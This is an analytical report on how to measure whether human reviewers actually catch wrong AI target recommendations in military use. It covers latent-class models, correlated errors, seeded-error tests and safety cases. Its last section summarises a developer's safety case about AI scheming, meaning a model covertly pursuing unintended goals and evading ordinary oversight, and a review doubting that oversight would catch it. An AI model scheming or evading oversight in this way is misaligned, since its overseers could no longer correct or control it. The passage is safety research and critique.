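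Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Fifty contain a visible mistake, such as a label that the video contradicts, and each reviewer rejects these 90% of the time. The other 50 look exactly like correct recommendations, perhaps because a clinic opened after the last update to the list of protected sites. Each reviewer rejects these only 2% of the time, which is also the false-rejection rate for the 900 correct recommendations. Within each of the three groups, the reviewers decide independently. Three reviewers would on average produce these results:

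| Reviewers who reject | Visible errors | Convincing errors | Correct recommendations | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 36.45 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 36.46 |
| 2 | 12.15 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 13.27 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.88 | 51.86 | 56.09 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 47.06 | 847.07 | 894.18 |

Apart from rounding, each number in the column for convincing errors is one-eighteenth of the number beside it for correct recommendations. Each pattern of verdicts therefore makes up the same share of both groups, and the verdicts cannot distinguish convincing errors from correct recommendations.

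A latent-class model that sorts recommendations into two classes fits the totals perfectly, but it puts the 50 visible errors in one class and everything else in the other. Its estimates are therefore that 5% of recommendations are wrong and that each reviewer has a detection rate of 0.9. In fact, 10% are wrong and the detection rate is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.46. Only the estimate of the false-rejection rate is correct.

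The model is even less accurate for the approved list. It implies that about one in 18,000 of the entries approved by all three reviewers is wrong, but about 47 of 894 are wrong, or one in 19.

Adding reviewers does not reveal the problem. Ten reviewers would supply 1,023 free counts for a model with 21 unknowns, which sounds like a severe test. But the convincing errors would still draw the same verdicts as correct recommendations, and the two-class model would still fit exactly. The same verdicts are compatible with any number of convincing errors:

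| Convincing errors per 1,000 | Share of recommendations that are wrong | True detection rate | Detection rate in the model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 10% | 46% | 90% |
| 150 | 20% | 24% | 90% |
| 350 | 40% | 13% | 90% |

Real reviewers, unlike those in the example, might reject convincing errors slightly more often than correct recommendations, say 5% of the time instead of 2%. With enough reviewers and entries, a model might then find a third group. But we still could not tell from the model whether that group contained wrong recommendations that look nearly sound or correct ones that look slightly odd.

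A third group may still go unnoticed with realistic amounts of data. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, using tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. When they fitted a two-state model to a situation with additional hidden states, routine checks of fit could not reliably detect the mistake, even though the estimated error rates were heavily biased.

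### Estimates compared with known answers

Models like the one in the example can make this mistake because the grouping that best explains the reviewers' agreement may be "looks wrong to reviewers" rather than "is wrong". Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, draws on an earlier result by John Uebersax to show that the model can overstate the reviewers' accuracy. If the truth affects verdicts only through the hidden grouping, and the two error rates in the model add up to no more than 100%, the reviewers' true error rates are at least as high as the model's.

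Spencer gives two cases in which researchers knew the answers. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded survey questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade, and university records showed who had.

| Test or question | Share of true cases missed, from known answers | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
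| Hearing test 1 | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Grade question 1 | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Grade question 2 | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| Grade question 3 | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The survey closely resembles the hidden-error example. A graduate who has forgotten a poor grade, or would rather not mention it, will probably deny it however the question is worded. In the model, these consistent denials count as evidence that there was no poor grade.

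Statisticians have tried to allow for shared errors inside the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes some versions that add terms for correlations between particular tests, and others that give each case a hidden trait that affects several tests at once. Choosing between them is hard because they can fit equally well. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this problem arises when there are few tests, and that the wrong choice biases the estimated error rates and share of true cases.

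*Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the bias can be. The researchers simulated five tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in 250 people, 8% of whom were infected. Each person had a hidden trait that affected all five tests. Without any verified diagnoses, the average bias in the estimated detection rates ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 points too high. In one simulated data set, one model's estimate of the share of people infected was 37.5%. The models' poor fit in this setting would have given a careful analyst some warning, but their estimates agreed with one another. A military force that tried three models and got similar answers could be misled by that agreement.

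These simulations also show that shared error does not always make reviewers look better than they are. Spencer's result depends on the truth having no further effect on verdicts once the hidden grouping is known. A trait that varies from case to case can violate this condition.

### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Zhang and Martinez, whose seven language models judged the same answers ten times each, measured how much the repetition added. If *N* verdicts on a case have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

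*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent verdicts. On the question set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Further repetition would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Even at a correlation of 0.50, a thousand verdicts are worth less than two.

The standard latent-class model, which omits this correlation, also underestimated the reviewers' total error (the sum of their two error rates) in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points.

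Using ten people instead of ten runs of the same software may not help much if the same errors deceive them all, even though people should differ more from one another. In the hidden-error example, two reviewers' verdicts on the wrong recommendations have a correlation of about 0.78, because each wrong recommendation is either easy for everyone to catch or nearly impossible for everyone. Ten reviewers therefore provide about as much information as 1.25 independent reviewers would for estimating the detection rate from a given set of errors.

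Software can sometimes find shared errors from verdicts alone. Jaffe and colleagues developed a method that detects groups of classifiers relying on the same hidden source by comparing how strongly different pairs agree. The method could show a force that the analysts on one shift copy each other, but it needs other reviewers who draw on different sources. If all reviewers depend on one source, their verdicts look the same as they would if that source were always right.

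### Bounds without independence

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study what can be learned from verdicts whose errors may be related in any way. They write about language models that label text, but the algebra also applies to human reviewers. Without further evidence, the share of wrong cases could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the verdicts might have nothing to do with the truth. The range stays the same even if we assume that wrong cases draw at least as many rejections as correct ones, because both could draw the same number.

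Evidence from cases with verified answers does narrow it. Suppose such evidence shows that a reviewer's detection rate is at least *d* and the false-rejection rate at most *f*. If the reviewer rejects a share *r* of all recommendations, the share that is wrong, *p*, must satisfy

(*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) ≤ *p* ≤ *r* / *d*.

If the lower limit is negative, the bound is zero, and if the upper one exceeds 1, the bound is 1.

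In the hidden-error example, each reviewer rejects 6.4% of recommendations. If verified cases show a detection rate of at least 0.35 and a false-rejection rate of at most 0.03, between 3.5% and 18.3% of recommendations are wrong. This range is wide, but it contains the true rate of 10%. If the force instead used the latent-class estimate of 0.9 as its minimum detection rate, the upper limit would be 7.1%, below the true rate. The accuracy of the limits therefore depends on the verified cases, which need to resemble the reviewers' current work.

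It also helps to record who gave each verdict, which a log entry such as "two of three approved" does not show. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to three language models that labelled toxic comments, using each model's verified accuracy made the range about half as wide as using only the number of votes.

### Which answers to verify

A force with limited time might choose to verify the recommendations that reviewers disagreed about. In the example, reviewers disagree on about 69 of every 1,000 recommendations, and these include only three of the 50 convincing errors. All three reviewers approved the other 47.

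Verifying only the entries that somebody rejected has the same flaw. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes two-test studies in which researchers verify a patient's condition only if at least one test is positive. Nobody then knows how many patients with two negative results are ill, and the standard models have no unique solution without extra assumptions.

A random sample of unanimous approvals is much more informative. In the example, a sample of 59 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong recommendation. The latent-class model predicts one such error in 18,000 unanimous approvals, so finding even one in 59 would be strong evidence against the model.

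Measuring the detection rate takes more work. In the example, a single reviewer rejects 64 recommendations, 46 of them wrong, and approves 936, 54 of them wrong. If the force verifies all 64 rejections and a random 300 of the approvals, it should find about 17 wrong approvals in the sample and estimate about 54 in all. The estimated detection rate is then 46/(46 + 54) = 0.46, with a rough 95% range of 0.38 to 0.58. This estimate requires 364 verifications, each of which might need new imagery, a second drone flight or several days of watching a site.

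Verifying a smaller sample of cases can still improve a statistical model. In simulations by Koukounari and colleagues, verifying 20% of cases greatly improved the estimates, although detection rates could still be biased by up to 10 points in the smaller samples. In follow-up work summarised in NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd found that verifying even a small share of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of shared error.

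Zhang and Martinez found a limit to this repair. In the settings where their AI reviewers did better than chance, labelling 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. This improvement is somewhat larger than a simple random sample would show, because they chose the labelled answers to match the true mix. The labels did not help the model tell which of the remaining answers were correct. A force could likewise learn that 5% of its approved list is wrong without learning which items are wrong.

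### Reviewers who do not see the AI's advice

Another remedy is to have some people judge the evidence without seeing the AI's recommendation. They watch the clip and write down what the lorry is carrying, and staff then compare their answers with the software's label. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar choice in checking labelled data. They prove that when reviewers share a bias, a method that treats their verdicts as independent can place increasing confidence in a wrong label. Asking another person for a fresh label can help where asking them to confirm the existing one may not, provided that the new answer depends on the truth in a way the earlier checks did not.

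Suppose reviewers miss 30 of the 50 convincing errors only because they have seen the AI's label, and the other 20 because data are missing. A group that does not see the label should catch 90% of the 30, which would raise the detection rate from 0.46 to about 0.72 and disagreements with the software from 64 to about 90 per 1,000 recommendations. Someone would still have to verify the extra 26 disagreements, because the verdicts alone cannot show which group is right. Neither group would detect the 20 errors caused by missing data.

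When the right answers are known, comparing AI-assisted and unassisted reviewers measures over-reliance directly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who did not respond to a claim, counted the cases in which assisted reviewers followed wrong advice and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, but unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement. A force that uses a separate group without AI advice should therefore expect that group to make some mistakes the software would have prevented, and to take up reviewing time.

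### How to make and place seeded errors

A force can plant recommendations it knows are wrong in reviewers' work and measure how often they catch them. These seeded errors let it test reviewers without waiting to learn which real recommendations were wrong. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend seeded errors where natural ones are too rare for a test. They cite the faults programmers plant to test software and the simulated emergencies used to retrain nuclear reactor operators.

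A test team could create a test case with a known error by changing one thing in an entry that independent evidence shows to be correct. The team might replace the label on a vehicle, attach an old phone record, or leave a clinic off a copy of the list of protected sites. Before anyone reviews the entry, the team should write down what is wrong, which evidence would reveal it, and what will count as catching it. Test cases can also come from past mistakes that investigators have confirmed.

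Seeded entries have to arrive in the same format as real ones, at unpredictable times and on every shift. If a seeded entry has an odd timestamp, the reviewer may spot it from the timestamp without checking its content. The team also needs entries it knows are correct, to measure the false-rejection rate.

In live targeting, the team must also make sure that nobody acts on a seeded error. A hidden marker could stop the entry after the last sign-off, but if the marker failed, the error could lead to a strike on a false target. Seeding errors on a separate training network avoids this danger, though reviewers then know that the work is practice. A force might reasonably start with a training network and use live seeding only for assessments that cannot lead directly to a strike.

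The team has to make some scoring decisions in advance, such as whether sending an entry back for more information counts as a rejection. It should also record the reason for each rejection. A reviewer who rejects the lorry entry because a house is nearby has stopped a wrong recommendation, but has not noticed that the label is false and might miss the same mistake on an empty road.

Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard index called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person separates wrong cases from correct ones:

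*d*′ = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The index is useful for spotting a reviewer who has become more suspicious without becoming more perceptive. For the reviewer whom a warning about automation bias made more sceptical in an earlier example, *d*′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.2, although the detection rate rose.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

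If a reviewer misses a share *m* of a certain kind of error, the chance of catching *n* of them in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With *m* = 5% and *n* = 59, the chance is 0.95^59 = 4.8%. A reviewer who catches all 59 has therefore done something that a reviewer with a miss rate of 5% or more would do less than 5% of the time. This supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. For a miss rate below 1%, the required number is 299, since 0.99^299 is also just under 5%. If the test allows some misses, it has to be longer:

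| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed to support a miss rate under 5% | Seeded errors needed to support a miss rate under 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team must choose the row before the test, because the stated confidence is too high if the team extends the test whenever somebody misses an error.

Good reviewers will often fail the shortest version of the test, which requires catching 59 errors in a row. A reviewer who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of passing. Longer tests that permit a few misses are fairer to such reviewers, but they require more test cases.

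Most of the reviewers in the examples so far would fail any of these tests, because they miss 30% or more of wrong recommendations. Estimating their detection rate makes more sense. A reviewer who catches 60 of 100 seeded errors probably has a detection rate between 50% and 69% for errors of that kind.

The 59 errors also have to be different from one another. If ten reviewers each see the same six errors, the test produces 60 verdicts but gives little evidence of how the reviewers would handle a seventh error. A perfect group score also does not show that every reviewer is competent. If 60 different errors are split evenly among ten reviewers, a reviewer who misses 30% of errors has a 12% chance of catching all six they are given.

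In the operations centre with 1,000 recommendations a day, ten seeded errors a day would add 1% to the workload. At 864 seconds each, they would take 2.4 hours a day to review. The centre would accumulate 59 seeded errors in six days and 299 in a month. Testing each of forty analysts on 59 errors would require 2,360 seeded errors, which would take almost eight months at this rate.

### What a seeded test can miss

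Gan and Gan point out that seeded cases measure detection only for the kinds of error that the test team planted. In the hidden-error example, a team that bases its cases on errors reviewers have already caught will plant visible errors. Reviewers will catch 90% of them, as the latent-class model predicts, so the two methods will agree on a detection rate of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.46.

Even when the team includes both kinds of error, their proportions affect the measured catch rate. If 80% of the seeded errors are visible and 20% are convincing, reviewers will catch about 72% of them, but only 46% of errors in real work, where the two kinds are equally common. Results should therefore be reported by type of error. Ideas for seeded errors should also come from outside the reviewing team, for example from investigations of past strikes or from analysts who use other data.

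Planting a test case with an outdated list of protected sites tests whether reviewers check sources other than the system's display. If no reviewer catches the error, reviewers may need access to newer information rather than more training.

The frequency of errors also affects the result. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, as happens in baggage screening. If 1% of real recommendations are wrong and the team adds 100 seeded errors to every 1,000 entries, reviewers see errors about ten times as often as they would without the test. This may make them more alert, so the test would overstate their normal performance. Seeding fewer errors reduces this problem, but the test takes longer. A force could instead seed errors permanently to keep reviewers attentive, but the measured rate would then apply only while the seeding continues.

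Reviewers may also recognise the tests. Suppose they identify 30% of seeded errors as tests, always reject those, and catch 46% of the rest. The measured detection rate would be 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.46) = 62%. The team could interview reviewers afterwards to find out how many tests they recognised. It could also compare how long they spend on seeded and real entries, since unusually long reviews of seeded entries suggest that reviewers noticed something unusual about them.

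### Checking skill that fades

Test results also go out of date. Reviewers who routinely rely on software may lose the ability to check its work, especially if a second automated tool, such as an alert about nearby hospitals, does most of the detailed checking.

Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After several centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the patients could explain part of the fall.

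Their own contribution is a model of an organisation that pays for practice and training only as far as these reduce its total costs. As the automated check improves, human skill is worth less from day to day, so the organisation maintains less of it:

| Automated check (simulated) | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
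| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These results come from chosen assumptions, not measurements, but they show why testing reviewers only with their usual software can mislead. The organisation with the best result in the middle column has the worst in the last one. A military force has particular reason to test reviewers both with and without the software, because an enemy may try to disable it, perhaps just before sending misleading data.

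Retraining after a failure may take effect too late. In another calculation by Gan and Gan, reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay at the required skill level until the training takes effect, they must start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times that level.

Other professions already require practice. Gan and Gan note that American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A similar rule could require target analysts to complete a minimum number of reviews without the AI's advice and take a regular test on seeded errors. The right minimum is unknown. Finding it would take repeated tests, and small losses of skill are hard to measure.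 In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases is too small to detect the loss from a single period.

### The truth after a strike

A strike may show whether a recommendation was right, or it may destroy the evidence. If the lorry explodes repeatedly after the first blast, it was probably carrying munitions, though fuel could look similar. If it burns quietly, it may have been carrying pipes or an unloaded launcher. A team on the ground could tell what it was carrying, but the force may not control the area. The people killed are harder to identify than a vehicle.

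The people who assess the damage may share the reviewers' errors. If they use the same imagery and the same outdated list, they will record a strike on an unlisted clinic as a success. The reviewers in the example would again appear to have a detection rate of 0.9 when judged against these findings. In an earlier example, judging an analyst against a fallible senior officer made the analyst look worse. But Subtil and colleagues show that judging one imperfect test against another can make the first look better than it is if both tend to make the same mistakes. The assessors therefore need evidence that the reviewers did not have, such as hospital records, witness accounts or a visit to the site.

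Rejected recommendations have the opposite problem, because there is no strike to assess. Sometimes it is still possible to find out what the target was. A drone could follow the lorry to a building site and film workers unloading the pipes. But that takes the drone away from other work, and commanders have little reason to use it on a target they have already decided not to hit.

Doctors have the reverse problem, since they usually verify the patients who test positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, tested methods that correct for this and found them inadequate when few missed cases are found. In one simulated data set with zero to four missed cases, the corrected score for a test's accuracy ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

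A force that verifies only approved recommendations can still put an upper limit on the detection rate. In the hidden-error example, a complete check of one reviewer's 936 approvals would find 54 wrong ones. The reviewer rejected 64 recommendations, so even if every rejection was justified, the detection rate could be at most 64/(64 + 54) = 54%, which would disprove the estimate of 0.9.

Investigations that follow public complaints cannot replace such a check. The Minab strike led to an official inquiry, but a strike on a lorry full of pipes might never attract attention. Errors found this way are likely to be the most visible and most harmful, so their number is a poor guide to how many others there were. Choosing strikes for verification at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, would avoid this bias.

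Even after a complete investigation, the force still has to decide what to count as a mistake. Spencer describes the same ambiguity in criminal trials. If a defendant committed the crime but the evidence is too weak to prove it, "not guilty" is the right verdict on the evidence even though it is factually wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who approved any of the 50 convincing errors acted reasonably on the information available. An inquiry into the conduct of individual reviewers should take that into account. But if the force leaves those 50 out when it measures the safeguard, it will report a detection rate of 90%, although reviewers approved more than half of the wrong recommendations.

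## Human sign-off in a safety case

A force that knows its reviewers' detection rate still has to decide whether that rate is good enough for the intended use. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence justify such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the three parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "reviewers reject at least 80% of wrong recommendations". Evidence consists of test results, records and other established facts. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim.

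Safety engineers also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the case may fail. Some defeaters rebut a claim, as would a finding that reviewers miss half of the wrong recommendations. Others undercut the evidence without showing that the claim is false. If reviewers had 14 minutes per entry in a test but have two in operations, the test result may be accurate but weak evidence of how they perform in operations. A safety case is therefore never proof, and a new defeater can reopen it at any time. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a definition in which a safety case provides "defeasible reasons for believing that a claim is true".

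### A case for target recommendations

For the operations centre with 1,000 recommendations a day, the top claim of a safety case that relies on sign-off could be that, in normal operations, reviewers approve wrong recommendations in at most 1% of all cases. Three smaller claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of recommendations are wrong | Investigators checked a random 1,000 and found 50 wrong | The enemy has changed its vehicles since the check |
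| Reviewers reject at least 80% of wrong recommendations | Reviewers caught 80 of 100 seeded errors | Real errors may look more convincing than the seeded ones |
| No strike goes ahead on a rejected recommendation | Orders, software permissions and strike records | A commander may reverse the rejection |

The argument multiplies the rate of wrong recommendations by the rate at which reviewers miss them. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss 20% of those, they approve wrong recommendations in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of cases, or 10 a day if the system makes 1,000 recommendations a day. The third claim is necessary because a rejection has no effect if somebody overrules it.

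A shorter case might read, "A qualified officer reviews every recommendation, so wrong recommendations do not lead to strikes." Sign-off records can support the claim that an officer reviews every recommendation. Writing the argument out makes it easy to see that the conclusion also depends on officers noticing and rejecting the wrong recommendations they review, and the case offers no evidence that they do.

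The figures in the longer case are also uncertain. With 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and 20 misses in 100 tests, the true error rate could be as high as about 6.5% and the true miss rate as high as about 29%. Multiplying these upper limits gives 1.9%, so at 95% confidence the evidence supports a claim of "below 2%", but not "at most 1%".

The force also has to justify its limit of ten wrong approvals a day, which may be far too many. To reduce that to one a day with the same software, reviewers could miss no more than 2% of errors. They would need to catch 149 seeded errors in a row to support that miss rate at 95% confidence.

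A force can address some defeaters without more testing. If outdated lists of protected sites undermine the second claim, the force can connect the software to a current list or restrict the claim to areas where staff have updated the list within the past month. It can also accept the remaining doubt, as long as whoever approves the system knows about it.

### What British and American rules require

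The main British text on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which covers decision support as well as weapons. It requires development teams to analyse how work is divided between people and AI. Teams do this partly to understand what humans contribute to safety, to ensure that humans remain accountable for the system's effects, and to provide evidence for safety cases and legal reviews. They must also identify the hazards that AI introduces and write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria.

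Together, these provisions nearly require the case above. If a team gives the analyst the job of catching wrong recommendations, a detection rate is the obvious acceptance criterion, although the rules on human-AI teams do not name one. Another provision requires teams that test outside the final operational system, such as on a training network, to analyse how the two environments differ and deal with the differences.

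The rules are less binding than the word "must" suggests. A cover note describes JSP 936 as an "ideal end state" and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a law firm's summary of JSP 936, says that risks specific to AI belong in a system's broader safety case. Defence Standard 00-056, which sets safety requirements for military contractors, uses the same concept. The Ministry of Defence's more general guidance, *JSP 815 Element 12* (2026), calls for an objective examination of evidence and an independent assessment of how well an organisation manages risk. A unit would not meet this guidance by reporting only its own sign-off totals.

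The American directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes much decision-support software, does not require a safety case. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's software procurement route, using scenarios that included a targeting AI. It found that policy often contained suitable controls, but the guidance that programme staff follow did not consistently include them. Unless officials already know to ask for a control, a programme is likely to depend on the contractor's own approach or on local expertise.

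*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising all the evidence about an American defence AI system, from the origin of its training data to its test reports, around explicit assurance claims. This would bring American practice closer to British practice, but it is not required.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A force that finds 10 wrong approvals a day unacceptable might add a second reviewer and let either one block an entry. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

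*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate of each reviewer. With 50 wrong recommendations a day, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both reviewers miss | Wrong approvals a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 40% of the errors that the first one missed, despite catching 80% of errors overall. If a safety case treated their misses as independent, its estimate of wrong approvals would be a third of the true number. The correlation was about 0.78 in the hidden-error example, where some errors looked sound to everyone. At that level, adding the second reviewer would reduce the share of missed errors only from 20% to about 16%.

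*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the same multiplication to a human and an AI. The paper objects to a benchmark that rated AI models unsafe for laboratories because they failed to identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that an imperfect AI can still be useful because an accident requires both the person and the AI to miss the same hazard. The paper calculates that if a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, 8% will get past both.

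The calculation is correct only if the misses are unrelated. The next table repeats Radpour's three scenarios with a correlation of 0.5. For miss rates *m* and *n* with correlation *ρ* between the misses, the joint miss rate is *mn* + *ρ*√[*m*(1 − *m*)*n*(1 − *n*)].

| Human misses | AI misses | Both miss, unrelated | Both miss, correlation 0.5 | Benefit of adding the AI, in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
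| 20% | 40% | 8% | 17.8% | 12 falls to 2.2 |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 15.2% | 14 falls to 4.8 |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 35 falls to 23.5 |

The AI still helps in every row, most of all when the human is tired and misses half the hazards. Radpour's broader point, that a benchmark score alone does not determine how safe a workplace is, therefore still holds. But in the first scenario, most of the benefit depends on Radpour's untested assumption that an advisory AI's errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, and gives uncritical deference to the AI as an example. The clinical study Radpour cites, in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, is good evidence of a benefit but does not show that the remaining errors were uncorrelated.

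Sign-off also reverses the roles in Radpour's example, where the person and the AI are both looking for a hazard that already exists in the laboratory. A false alarm there mostly wastes time. When software recommends targets, a false alarm is itself the hazard, because it proposes a strike on the wrong target, such as a lorry full of water pipes. The AI is the source of the error, so its accuracy cannot count as a second check on that error.

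The multiplication in the target-recommendation case is valid for a different reason. It multiplies the chance that a recommendation is wrong by the chance that reviewers miss an error when there is one. This does not require independence, but the 20% must be the rate at which reviewers miss the software's own errors. If reviewers misjudge 20% of video clips in general but 60% of those that mislead the software, they will approve wrong recommendations in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of cases.

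### What each kind of evidence supports

The second claim in the case, that reviewers reject at least 80% of wrong recommendations, is the hardest to support. A force might offer six kinds of evidence for it:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Defeater that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval logs | An authorised person approved each entry at a recorded time | The person may not have checked it, and the log does not identify wrong recommendations |
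| Agreement coefficients | Reviewers give similar verdicts on the same entries | They may share a mistake or approve nearly everything |
| Reviewer classes | Reviewers appear to follow more than one standard | The classes may be slices of a continuous range, and do not show which standard is right |
| Latent-class error rates | Reviewers have certain detection and false-rejection rates, if the model's assumptions hold | Errors that look sound to everyone count as correct recommendations |
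| Advice experiments | Similar people tend to follow or resist wrong advice in a similar task | Stakes, workload and the frequency of errors may differ in operations |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers catch a stated share of the kinds of error planted | Real errors may be of other kinds, or reviewers may recognise the tests |

Only seeded errors measure how often the reviewers catch wrong recommendations in their actual work. Advice experiments measure a similar rate, but with other people or in other conditions. As the cadet and Israeli results showed, even a finding about trust in AI may be a poor guide to how many wrong recommendations people catch.

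Several of the other kinds of evidence are more useful for challenging a safety case than for supporting one. For example, an approval log can rule out careful review but cannot show that it took place. Evidence that reviewers follow two standards would undercut the claim that a single detection rate applies to the whole centre, since the rate would depend on who was on duty.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by someone who is formally present but cannot exercise independent judgment. They note that a high share of unchanged approvals may reflect either a good model or ceremonial review. To tell these apart, they suggest tracking review time, override and escalation rates, and the detection rate for seeded errors. Review time and override and escalation rates can reveal obvious neglect, but base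 rates make them hard to interpret, since a good reviewer of accurate software will also rarely override it.

Approval logs, agreement coefficients and latent-class estimates all depend on the same human verdicts. Combining them does not necessarily make the evidence stronger, so a safety case should not present them as three independent reasons for confidence.

### An AI reviewer accepted for its consistency

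Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system for evaluating suppliers' bids for public contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and then resolve their differences. In the pilot, an AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two scorers. Since nobody knows the correct score for a bid, Lee and colleagues claim in the safety case only that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

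The main evidence comes from 200 synthetic tenders. Two human reviewers disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and a human and the AI disagreed in 2.8%. The researchers had set a limit of 5%, and concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

The inconsistency rate between two reviewers can fall even when they make more mistakes. For example, in a set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with known answers, two human reviewers might each get 15 wrong, but never the same ones. They would then disagree on 30 decisions (3.0%) and have a chance to discuss every mistake. If an AI replaces one of them and gets 33 wrong, including 10 of the 15 that the remaining human gets wrong, the number of disagreements falls to 23 + 5 = 28 (2.8%). The AI makes more than twice as many mistakes as the person it replaced, and 10 mistakes now pass without discussion.

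The measured difference of 0.2 percentage points is also tiny. If each of the 200 tenders counts once, it amounts to less than half a tender, and a 95% interval around the 2.8% rate runs from about 1% to 6%, which includes rates above the 5% limit. Several scores per tender could make the estimate more precise. The paper is also unclear about what the limit applies to. Its general method applies such a limit to the difference between the old and new arrangements, but the case study applies it to the 2.8% rate itself.

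Lee and colleagues acknowledge the lack of correct answers, and they avoided training the AI on past decisions because that could have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. Their general method also calls for tests of ability, adversarial exercises and expert panels. In the case study, the researchers say they also measured fairness and the quality of justifications, but they report only the inconsistency rates.

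Comparison with existing practice may be the best option when there is no right answer, as with a contested judgment about proportionality. It is a poor choice for a question such as what the lorry was carrying, which somebody could check. The comparison also assumes that existing practice is acceptable, which it may not be if analysts approve nearly everything.

### DeepMind's assumption about oversight

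Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini did not have both. It based the stealth requirement on the premise that people under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so.

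*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines the evidence for the case's oversight premise. DeepMind had labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short passage comparing AI systems with employees. The comparison works only if ordinary oversight is effective on people, the company supervises AI at least as closely, and AI resembles employees in the ways that matter for supervision. The reviewers concluded that the case had not established any of these points.

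Severe harm can occur under ordinary oversight even when nobody acts stealthily. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers.

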